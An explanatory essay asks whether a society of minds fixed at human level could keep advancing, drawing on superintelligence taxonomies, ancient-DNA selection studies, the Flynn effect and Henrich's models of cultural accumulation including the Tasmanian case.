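# Does progress have a ceiling in a society of human-level minds?

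## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The question is whether a society could keep advancing in knowledge and technology forever if its members never became more intelligent than people are now. The society has as many generations as it wants, and it can write books, build instruments, found universities and increase its population, but its members' brains and those of their descendants never improve. Progress has a ceiling if some generation learns the last thing that minds of this kind will ever discover.

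The molecular biologist Gunther Stent raised the question in 1969 in *The Coming of the Golden Age*, where he predicted that progress would end within decades. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected a world without superhuman minds to be both a golden age and an end of progress. He added that Stent himself had said such minds would overturn his forecast. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what a simulated society of uploaded humans would gain from ever faster hardware.

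A *human-level mind* is a mind with the reasoning ability, memory and learning capacity of present-day humans, whatever its material, so a computer program could be one. *Fixed cognition* means that nobody improves individual minds, although their tools, numbers, organisation and speed may change. Hutter treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by that measure a person scores higher with a library than without one. Under fixed cognition, a society can still become more capable in this way, including through *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and skills that generations build up beyond what one person could invent alone.

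Progress here means growth in knowledge and technical capability. It does not include moral progress or welfare, which need not advance at the same pace. Freethink's *How technocracy made us doubt progress* describes the philosopher Condorcet, who praised human perfectibility in writing while hiding from the French revolutionary government and later died in its jail. Moral progress was slow after that, while the railway, the telephone and the light bulb all arrived within about a century.

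### Three kinds of limit

The claim that progress will end can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. A *hard ceiling* is a level of knowledge or technology that a society approaches and can never pass. A *slowdown* is progress that keeps getting slower but has no upper limit. A *practical ceiling* is a level that a society could pass in principle but will never have enough time and resources to pass.

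Suppose we could measure knowledge in units. If the first generation adds 50 units and each later generation adds half as much as the one before it, the total approaches 100 but never reaches it. Suppose instead that the second generation adds 50/2, the third 50/3, the fourth 50/4 and so on. These additions also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any given number.

| Generation | Total with a hard ceiling at 100 | Total with a slowdown |
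|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 104.2 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 146.4 |
| 1,000 | just under 100 | 374.3 |

The two totals are the same for the first two generations and differ by only about four units in the third. A society with only its early record would have trouble telling which series its progress was following.

The slowdown in the table is roughly logarithmic, with every tenfold increase in the number of generations adding about 115 units. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in a 1978 book that scientific research has logarithmically decreasing returns. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, a later test on publication data from 19th-century mathematics and physics, found that the principle held except in the early phases of the disciplines. Logarithmic growth has no ceiling, but it can become extremely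 slow. The slowdown series would take about 272 million generations to reach 1,000 units, which at 25 years a generation is longer than the Earth has existed.

Limited resources can also turn a slowdown into a practical ceiling. If each discovery takes twice as much labour as the one before, starting at 1 unit, a society with a million units of labour can make 19 discoveries but not a twentieth. A society with a thousand times as much labour can make 29. Extra people or faster minds can therefore raise a practical ceiling, unlike a hard one, though in this example they raise it only a little.

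A subject can have both a hard ceiling and a practical one. Hutter uses games as illustrations. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that players can easily learn, and once they have learned it they can't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer could find it by searching every line to the end of the game, so players can keep improving without ever reaching it. The hard ceiling in chess doesn't affect anyone's play, because a practical ceiling lies below it.

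Writers often offer evidence for one kind of limit as if it established another. *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, an Edge essay by the science journalist John Horgan, predicts that research may yield "only incremental returns", which is a weaker claim than its title makes. Increments that never stop may add up to a slowdown or converge on a ceiling, and their small size does not settle which. Horgan's later Scientific American column, *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, covers a meeting whose organisers asked the participants whether science was slowing down. Some biologists there scoffed and pointed to advances such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Even if they were wrong, a slowdown would not show that science had hit a wall. Bostrom (2009), *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later book, calls human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting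 factor" in the development of civilisation. Such a factor may slow development without setting a level at which it has to stop.

Stent's argument mixed several kinds of limit. According to reviews of the book by Dickerson and Delbrück, two Caltech professors, Stent held that chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left, that physics would become too expensive, and that evolution might not have fitted the human brain for the mathematics of the future. An exhausted subject is a hard ceiling for every mind, while expense is a practical ceiling. An unsuitable brain would stop humans, but a better mind could continue.

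### Faster, more numerous or better

The question depends on a distinction in Vinge's essay. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in more than speed. Vinge conceded that it is hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he used the example of a dog's mind running very fast to suggest that the difference is profound. He also thought that much speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

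Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines each in an entry of the same name. A *speed superintelligence* has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but is much faster. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity. A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of lesser minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing mind or group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity.

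*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares being more intelligent to being a better baker, which can mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. It adds that speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person would. Extra people help most when a task splits into parts, and even then they have to spend effort on communicating.

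Under fixed cognition, the speed and number of minds can vary, but their quality stays fixed. The members of the society could think a thousand times faster than people do now, and there could be a thousand times as many of them, but none can be a quality superintelligence. This limit has to be enforced. Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a fast or populous society of human-level minds might well work out how to build a better mind. Fixed cognition allows the society to have that design but not to use the better mind.

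How much a society loses by having only human-level minds depends on whether some truths are beyond those minds, which is disputed. *Cognitive closure* is the inability of a kind of mind to grasp some truth however long it tries. *Universality* is the claim that human minds can, with enough time and external memory, understand anything that any mind can. If universality is true, the society may discover some truths later than a better mind would, but no truth is permanently closed to it. If human minds are closed to some truths, neither thinking faster nor adding more minds will help the society grasp them.

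Speed is easiest to vary when minds run as software. An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. A *virtual society* is a population of minds living in a simulated environment, which can run faster than the outside world. *Subjective time* is the time that passes for the minds inside. With a thousandfold speed-up, a thousand years of subjective time pass in one year outside.

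### The line between tools and minds

Holding cognition fixed requires a boundary between better tools and better minds, which some definitions of cognitive enhancement do not draw. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines it as the extension of the mind's core capacities through better "internal or external information processing systems", and Bostrom and Sandberg's *Cognitive Enhancement* uses nearly the same words. Under this definition, e-mail and academic peer review are enhancements, so a ban on enhancement would forbid most of scientists' daily work. Vinge similarly described computers and networks as intelligence amplification, and estimated in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

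The working rule is that the society may use external aids but may not change the mind itself. This rule holds fixed the general abilities that a person still has after putting every aid down.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) presents the most serious challenge to the rule. It imagines someone judging whether a shape on a screen would fit a socket. The person could rotate the shape mentally, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or use a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that the button's work does too. Players of the computer game Tetris already choose between the first two methods. Rotating a piece 90 degrees takes them about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds mentally, and they often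 press the button just to see whether the piece would fit. Clark and Chalmers also describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook where another visitor would remember it. They argue that the notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for others.

Clark and Chalmers may be right about where the mind stops, but the rule would still work. It only requires holding something constant while everything else varies. That can be the brain, with its basic and portable resources, which Clark and Chalmers accept as a proper object of study in its own right.

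Writing, then, clearly leaves minds at human level. It lets people store far more than they can remember, but it does not improve their memory once the paper is gone. A human-level mind has, by definition, the learning capacity of present-day humans, so whatever people can learn with that capacity falls within the condition. That includes reading, even though learning to read alters the brain, as all learning does, and Bostrom and Roache give education as their prime example of enhancement.

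Positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place, are partly marks on paper and partly a habit of thought. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, describe number systems as representations spread across the mind and its surroundings. The evidence that positional numerals are better than Roman ones is surprisingly thin. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, taught 204 adults the first twelve numbers of an invented notation, which was positional for half of them and Roman-style for the rest, and then asked them which of two numbers was larger. The Roman-style group did slightly better, even with numbers that had not appeared in the training. The experiment did not test multiplication, where theorists expect positional numerals to do better. Any difference in performance comes from the notation and not from a change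 in people's general abilities, so numerals count as tools.

A stimulant acts on the mind itself, so strictly it breaks the rule. The effects so far are modest. Bostrom and Roache say that biomedical methods typically improve performance on a test task by 10 to 20%, and they doubt whether such gains last or carry over to real work. Memory tricks can improve performance on a narrow task by 1,000% or more. But drugs can help more broadly than tricks and tools, because a drug that strengthens working memory helps with every task that relies on it. Coffee is acceptable because the present-day humans who set the baseline already drink it, but a pill that raised everyone's reasoning above the present human range would not be.

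Whether the society could use a brain implant depends more on what the implant does than on where it is. Vinge mentions a direct link to the brain that carries 100 bits per second, for stroke patients who would otherwise have to pick from menus. Such a link does the job of a keyboard, but an implant that let its owner hold many more ideas in mind at once would change the mind, so the society could not use it. Hutter adds that as more and more technology is attached to a brain, the artificial part does the growing and eventually makes the biological part superfluous.

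A computer that checks proofs is a tool, even when no person could finish the same check. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*), and Lean's developers recommend running independent checkers as well. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) put all 175,187 files through the kernel and ran a second, separately written checker over the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend, without an error. Each step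 in such a check applies a fixed rule that a person could also apply, so the checker adds speed and reliability but no ideas.

Alpöge found the proof with Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and Breitner calls the proof AI-written. Whether this breaks the condition of fixed cognition depends on who did the reasoning, not on whether mathematicians can follow it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long two days after the release and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, but two days is far too short to show that mathematicians can't follow the argument. An AI that reasons better than its users breaks the condition, even though nobody's brain has changed, because it takes over choosing which ideas to try and working out where they lead. A society that relies on such an AI has a better mind among its members, so its discoveries don't show how far human-level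 minds would have got without it. An AI that reasons only as well as people do is one more human-level mind, which the condition allows. The rule gives only rough guidance for the many kinds of software that fall between a calculator and an AI that reasons better than its users.

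## Whether human progress has come from culture rather than genes

Nobody can hold a society's brains fixed for thousands of years and watch what happens, but human history may have come close to that experiment. The argument from history has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains have changed little over some tens of thousands of years.
2. What people know and can make has increased enormously in that time.
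3. Large progress is therefore possible without better brains.

The first premise concerns what people inherit, not what they learn.

Few people would dispute the second premise, although the size of the increase is hard to measure. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy has taken to double: 250,000 years before farming, 900 years in the farming era and 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growing a thousandfold takes about 9,000 years at the farming rate and 150 years at the industrial rate. Hanson based the first estimate on population growth, so part of the increase is in the number of people rather than in what each could do, though a larger population of Ice Age foragers would still have lacked vaccines and radios.

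### How fast culture changes

Culture is a more plausible source of human progress if it changes faster than bodies do. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, pointed out that scholars had long assumed this without testing it systematically. Some cases seem to contradict it. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Galápagos finches change measurably from one year to the next.

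Perreault collected 573 rates of change in human artefacts from the archaeological literature, mostly from North American sites, and compared them with 503 rates for animals, both living and fossil. Each artefact rate tracks a single measurement, such as the length of a projectile point, the thickness of a pot or the depth of a pit house. The unit is the darwin, which is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) per million years:

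rate = |ln(later size) − ln(earlier size)| ÷ (time in millions of years)

A projectile point that lengthens from 40 to 44 millimetres in a century changes at about 950 darwins. On average the artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, but those averages are misleading because the measured rate depends on the time between measurements. If a bird population's average beak size grows for ten years and then shrinks back over the next ten, the measured rate is high for either decade and zero for the full twenty years. Traits also tend to stabilise after a while, so measuring over a longer interval gives a lower rate.

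To correct for this, Perreault plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its time interval and fitted one line to the artefacts and another to the animals. When the interval is ten times longer, the typical rate falls to about a quarter for artefacts and about a sixth for animals. The two lines cross at an interval of about a month, and over longer intervals culture changes faster.

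| Time interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in technologies | How many times faster technology changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| One year | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 |

Perreault also recalculated the rates per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years and leaving out the fossils. By this measure, culture changed faster than biology over every time interval, so people can adapt at the pace of a short-lived species while keeping their long childhoods and large brains.

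The gap in the table may widen partly because the animal rates over short intervals include changes that aren't genetic. Animals can change within their lifetimes without any change in their genes, for example by growing larger when food is plentiful. If this effect, which biologists call plasticity, accounts for some of the rapid change over short intervals, then genetic evolution is even slower over those intervals than the table suggests, and its rate falls less steeply with time. The archaeological rates may be too low as well. When artefacts change very quickly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people replaced them, so the fastest cultural changes may be missing from the data.

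Perreault's results support the argument less directly than they first appear to. The study measured changes in artefacts, such as the thickness of pots, whether or not they were improvements. It also compared artefacts with the bodies of other animals, not with human brains, so it makes culture a credible source of rapid progress but doesn't show that brains stayed the same. It somewhat weakens the second premise too, because archaeologists can usually measure recent artefacts over shorter intervals than old ones, and part of the apparent acceleration in technology comes from this difference in measurement.

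### When people acquired their present abilities

The first premise needs a starting date. Modern humans appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago, but extensive art, bead necklaces and fast-changing tools came much later, mostly within the last 100,000 years. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributes the delay to genes. He argues that a mutation changed the brain about 50,000 years ago, perhaps by making fully modern language possible, and that this led to the new behaviour.

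The first premise would still hold if Klein were right, since brains could have stayed the same for the last 50,000 years. But his account would be a bad precedent for a society with fixed cognition, because people with nearly modern bodies would have made little progress for more than 200,000 years, until they evolved a better brain. If human-level minds have a ceiling, our own history would look the same to more capable minds.

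In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that there had been no sudden change. The European record looks like a revolution because modern humans reached Europe late and brought their customs with them. In Africa, blades, bone tools, fishing, pigments and the long-distance transport of stone appear at different times and places, many of them tens of thousands of years before Klein's date. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence in 2023 and found that innovations appeared in some regions and not in others, and lasted for different lengths of time, rather than building up smoothly across the continent. A change in the brain does not easily explain this pattern, because a population can stop making beads without losing the genes that let it make them.

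The geneticist David Reich describes a more direct test in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. If a crucial mutation had spread to everyone, all living people would have inherited the stretch of DNA around it from a fairly recent common ancestor. In 2016 Swapan Mallick, Reich and colleagues searched the genome for stretches that nearly everyone shares through an ancestor of the last 100,000 or 200,000 years. They found none with a shared ancestor more recent than 400,000 or 500,000 years ago.

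That result is strong evidence against a single mutation at Klein's date. Reich notes that it does not exclude a shift in many genes at once, each with a small effect. The fossils are consistent with such a shift. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported that human brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago but became rounder gradually, reaching their present shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the change in shape affected thinking.

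Reich gives two reasons for thinking that modern abilities arose early. The Khoisan of southern Africa and the rainforest hunter-gatherers of central Africa get a substantial part of their ancestry from branches that separated from other people's 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, yet members of these groups can go to college and do everything anyone else does. Later interbreeding could have brought them some newer genetic variants, but the 2016 search should have found any single indispensable variant that reached everybody.

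The other reason is the timing of farming. Most people alive today descend largely from a population that lived around 70,000 years ago and then dispersed. Its descendants in the Americas, New Guinea, East Asia and elsewhere took up farming separately, all within the last 12,000 years. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each group had independently evolved the necessary intelligence at about the same time. More probably, their common ancestors already had it, and something else was missing for 40,000 years or more. Reich reports, with some amazement, that climate scientists have told him it was a stable climate.

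### Bursts of invention without new brains

Klein's argument relies on the intuition that a sudden change in tools needs a cause outside culture. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which culture alone can produce such a change. Members of a simulated population occasionally have a major idea, called a lucky leap. Each leap makes a set of smaller inventions useful, as a bow makes it worth inventing a quiver. The population also forgets tools at random, and if it forgets a major invention, it loses the smaller ones that depended on it.

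A population like this does not accumulate tools forever. The more tools it has, the more it loses in each period, until losses balance inventions. In one simulation, a population of 20 levelled off at around 480 tools. In the simplest version of the model, the number of major inventions at this plateau is

*n* = *N*² × *P*(leap) ÷ *P*(loss)

where *N* is the size of the population, *P*(leap) is each person's chance of a major idea in each period and *P*(loss) sets the rate of forgetting.

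Kolodny and colleagues represent Klein's smarter brain as an increase in *P*(leap), each person's chance of a major idea. Archaeologists would struggle to detect this increase because, in the formula, doubling *P*(leap) has the same effect as halving *P*(loss), the rate of forgetting. Either change doubles the number of inventions at the plateau, and a new way of preserving knowledge might bring about the second. When people in the model can also combine old inventions into new ones, the number of combinations depends on the square of *P*(leap)/*P*(loss), so the two changes still have the same effect. The plateau also rises if an invention increases the food supply and therefore the population. Because such inventions are rare, the simulated record has long flat periods and abrupt jumps, even though nobody's brain improves.

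The model shows only that culture can produce such a pattern. Kolodny and colleagues chose jump sizes that would be easy to see in a graph rather than estimating them from archaeological data. Still, this possibility undermines the inference that a burst of new tools must reflect a new kind of brain. Researchers would need biological evidence to establish a biological change, and the search for a decisive mutation has so far produced none.

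### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Natural selection has also kept changing human genes, however. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, using DNA from 15,836 ancient people of Europe and the Near East, including 10,016 whose data were new. Their findings overturned the view, held by most geneticists until recently, that selection had done little to humans since they left Africa.

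Migration makes selection hard to detect. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago, almost every genetic variant there changed in frequency, whether or not it was useful. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether knowing when a person lived helps predict which variants that person carried, after accounting for the person's relatedness to everyone else in the sample. This test identifies variants that kept spreading within many separate populations, rather than those that arrived with migrants. They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% probable and estimated that there are at least 3,800 in all. But this kind of selection accounts for only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency, and the rest came from migration, chance and other processes.

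Some of these changes involve variants associated with mental abilities today. Researchers measure such associations with a *polygenic score*, which adds up a person's variants, weighting each by its statistical link with some trait in living people. Over 10,000 years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for performance on intelligence tests, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ. On an IQ test it is 15 points.) The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

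Other researchers have found similar trends. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* covers 3,244 ancient West Eurasians from the last 18,775 years and finds that a genetic score for general cognition rose over that period, while a separate score built from variants linked to language stayed flat. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues examined 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia and found that selection there had favoured many of the same variants and traits as in the west.

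Taken literally, the first premise is therefore false for genes, at least in the regions studied. Whether it is false for mental ability depends on what the scores mean for people who lived thousands of years ago. The variants associated with smoking today show how such scores can mislead. They have been getting rarer in Europe for 10,000 years, but Europeans have smoked tobacco for only about 460 (Zimmer 2026, New York Times), so selection must have acted on some other effect of those variants.

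The same may be true of schooling, which hardly anyone had in the Bronze Age. Reich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the schooling score also correlates with body weight, walking pace and the age at which women have their first child. In Icelandic data from the last century, the sign of selection on schooling disappears once researchers control for age at first birth. Reich guesses that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead or put off rewards. Akbari and colleagues add that the variants behind higher test scores overlap heavily with those behind lower body fat, so selection for one trait could have changed the other too.

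Culture also changes the effects of genes. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that cultural change can mask a genetic effect, expose it or even reverse it. For example, a variant that helps people remember what they hear may matter a lot in a village without writing but very little in an office. A genetic score based on modern, schooled populations measures the effects of genes in that setting.

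Comparisons between populations are even less reliable. Reich mentions that the hunter-gatherers of ancient Europe average three standard deviations below modern people on the genetic score for intelligence tests. If the score measured ability, a typical hunter-gatherer would rank below more than 99% of people alive today, which is hard to believe of people who had to find food, make every tool and survive winters with what they knew. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, explains one way such scores go wrong. Most variants in a score are only markers that tend to be inherited along with the variants that affect the trait, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations.

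Geneticists also disagree about whether the trend is real. Zimmer quotes Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier study in Reich's laboratory, as "less convinced by the evidence for polygenic selection" than by the evidence for individual variants. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) warn in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* that slight differences in ancestry among the living people whose data supply the weights can create a false appearance of selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, for example, attributes the difference in height between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection.

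Akbari and colleagues anticipated the objection. When they corrected for ancestry, an enormous trend in height vanished from their data, but the trend in schooling remained. They found it again when they recalculated the schooling score with weights from East Asia, whose population history could not produce a false trend in Europe. Comparisons within families, which remove differences in ancestry altogether, also supported the trend, but only weakly, because the family studies are small. The trend is probably real, although its meaning is unclear. The results don't rule out genetic gains in intelligence or health, but the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that they "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier".

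Even if the score for intelligence tests did measure ability, so that selection added the equivalent of 11 IQ points in 10,000 years, the argument can still hold, because almost all of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. After that the trend falls to around zero. West Eurasians have acquired printing presses, steam engines and antibiotics since Roman times without any detectable selection for higher scores. In Iceland the schooling score even fell over the last century, by about 0.1 standard deviations, some 16 times faster than its long-term rise.

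A subtler objection is that progress may require culture and genes to change together. Dairy farming made it useful for adults to digest milk, so the genes for doing so spread, which made herding more rewarding. If progress in knowledge depended on similar feedback, a society with fixed brains would eventually stall. But dairy farming began before those genes spread, and the last 2,000 years again suggest that later progress did not require genetic change first.

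### Brain size

Many anthropologists have concluded from skull measurements that human brains shrank after the Ice Age, by roughly a tenth on some estimates. Bodies became smaller too, which accounts for part of the difference. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago and proposed that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge and decisions within large societies. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the next year and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, and very few came from the period when the decline was supposed to have happened.

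The dispute has limited bearing on the argument. If brains did shrink, capability rose while they got smaller, which makes it easier to argue that progress came from culture rather than genes. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. Akbari and colleagues report a genetic correlation of only 0.26 between brain volume and years of schooling, where 1 would mean that the same genetic influences affected both.

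### Rising test scores

Intelligence test scores rose by around three IQ points a decade through much of the 20th century. The rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in 1987. A rate of 30 points a century is far too fast for natural selection, since even the most generous reading of the ancient DNA gives 11 points in 10,000 years.

Evidence from Norway supports the same conclusion without assuming anything about the speed of selection. The intelligence test scores of Norwegian military conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then declined. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported that both the rise and the decline also appear between older and younger brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have more children cannot explain these differences. Something in the men's surroundings must have changed,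 such as their schooling, health or pastimes.

The Flynn effect supports the argument by showing that performance on IQ tests can improve a great deal while genes stay the same. But if people really did become better at reasoning, then some modern progress came from better minds, even though culture improved them. Flynn doubted that intelligence itself had risen. By today's standards, the average person of 1900 would score about 70, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, and Flynn thought that conclusion absurd. He argued that modern people had instead become used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases, which the tests reward.

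Gains of this kind are possible with fixed cognition, but they may not continue for long. A society can introduce good nutrition and universal schooling only once, and the Norwegian decline suggests that in some countries the gains from them have already run out.

### What the past implies about a ceiling

The conclusion that large progress is possible without better brains holds up, and it is most secure for the last 2,000 years. Human-level minds have already reached the present state of knowledge, so any ceiling on their progress is above it. This doesn't show how far above, because a hard ceiling and a slowdown can look alike early on.

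Past plateaus don't help much in deciding between the two. In the model by Kolodny and colleagues, a population may spend most of its history on a plateau until a single invention ends it. Its members could easily mistake the plateau for a ceiling. But the model doesn't guarantee that another such invention always exists, and neither does the fact that people have found one every time so far.

While human brains stayed roughly constant, the population grew from perhaps thousands to billions, and writing, printing and schools spread across the world. This growth has so far always supported human progress, so there is no historical example of what minds like ours achieve once it stops.

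## How culture accumulates: numbers, contact and copying

The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), they used seven tools, four of them only for making arrows, along with four kinds of wood and six other materials. The maker had to straighten gnarled wood, carve a barbed head and attach feathers, and a small mistake could spoil the arrow. Probably no one person worked all of this out, but a population can do so over many generations because people copy what others know and occasionally improve on it.

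Most copies of a skill are worse than the original, so a skill can decay as it is passed on. The anthropologist Henrich built a mathematical model to find out when a skill decays and when it improves.

### Learning from the best

In the model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but they make different mistakes, and once in a while a mistake or an experiment is an improvement. The next generation then copies whoever is now most skilled.

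Two quantities describe the copying. The typical loss, α, is the gap between the original's skill and the most common level of skill among the copies. The spread, β, measures how much the copies differ from one another. Henrich gives the copies a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, called a Gumbel distribution. In each generation the average skill then changes by

change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

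where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the gain from copying the best person rather than an average one, and it increases with *N* because the best of 5,000 people usually stands further above the average than the best of 50. Skill grows if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

*N* > *e*^(α/β − 0.577)

Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a programming tutorial, illustrates this with two skills. Learners' copies have a spread of 1 for both skills, but a typical copy falls short of the original by 7 for the simpler skill and 9 for the harder one. A learner then has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the original at the simpler skill, and about 1 in 8,100 at the harder one.

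| Number of learners | Change per generation, simpler skill | Change per generation, harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

The simpler skill needs about 616 learners to improve, and the harder one needs about 4,550. A group of 1,000 gets better at the simpler skill while losing the harder one. A group of 5,000 improves at both because lucky copies turn up more often among more learners, even though each person learns no better than people in smaller groups.

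The required population rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill. A skill with a typical loss of 18, twice that of the harder skill, would need about 37 million learners. A larger spread lowers the required number, so a population whose members make varied mistakes can do better than one where everybody makes the same mistake.

### Where the growth stops

In this version of the model, a skill improves or declines forever at a steady rate. Mesoudi points out that this is unrealistic and suggests letting the copying loss grow with the skill, since more complex skills are harder to learn. With that change, the skill eventually reaches a plateau.

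Suppose the typical loss is always a tenth of the current average skill and the spread stays at 1. Skill rises until the loss cancels the gain, at a level of 10 × (0.577 + ln *N*). That is about 75 units for 1,000 learners, 98 for 10,000 and 144 for a million. If the thousand learners instead halve their copying loss, perhaps by writing instructions down, their plateau doubles to 150, slightly higher than the plateau for a million learners with the original loss.

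Population has a much larger effect on the plateau in the model by Kolodny and colleagues, where the number of major inventions increases with the square of the population. The number of useful combinations increases with the fourth power, so doubling the population gives four times as many major inventions and 16 times as many useful combinations of them. In both models, a larger population has a higher plateau, but neither uses measured rates of invention or forgetting, so they don't reliably show how much higher.

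Combination also explains why contact between populations matters. When the Khanty of Siberia began pulling their traditional sledges with snowmobiles, the sledges could not take the strain. One man made a stronger design by borrowing features that Russians had already developed for horse-drawn sledges. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models this process with populations that build up different sets of tools separately and migrants who bring the sets together, which makes new combinations possible.

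The *N* in Henrich's model is therefore the number of people who learn from one another, which may be larger or smaller than the number who live in one place. Vegvari and Foley (2014), in *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, simulated groups of foragers who could acquire up to ten skills for getting food. Groups that could learn from their neighbours always ended up with more skills than isolated ones. In one case, connected groups of about 63 people had seven skills per person, while isolated groups of about 292 people had 4.3. The connected groups had up to eight neighbours each, though, so their members may have had more potential teachers in total. Populations of similar size often acquired more skills when being more skilled let a person gather much more food, so numbers were not the only influence.

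### Tasmania

Henrich designed his model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the 18th century, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets. Henrich estimates that there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, of whom 800 to 1,000 would have been potential learners of any one skill.

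Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians once had more kinds of tools. At the site of Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for each bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for each bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools became somewhat finer. The model allows for both changes, because a population can fall below the size needed to maintain hard skills but stay above the size needed to maintain simple ones.

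A harsh climate doesn't explain Tasmania's small toolkit. Tierra del Fuego has similarly cold winds and lies further from the equator, yet its people had bows, nets, sewn clothing and four kinds of barbed spear. Its population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's and had contact with larger groups to the north.

But the evidence that the Tasmanians lost hard skills is weak. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Henrich himself wrote that they had "lost, or never developed" the other items on his list. He also reported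 doubts about whether they had ever fished, since the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals.

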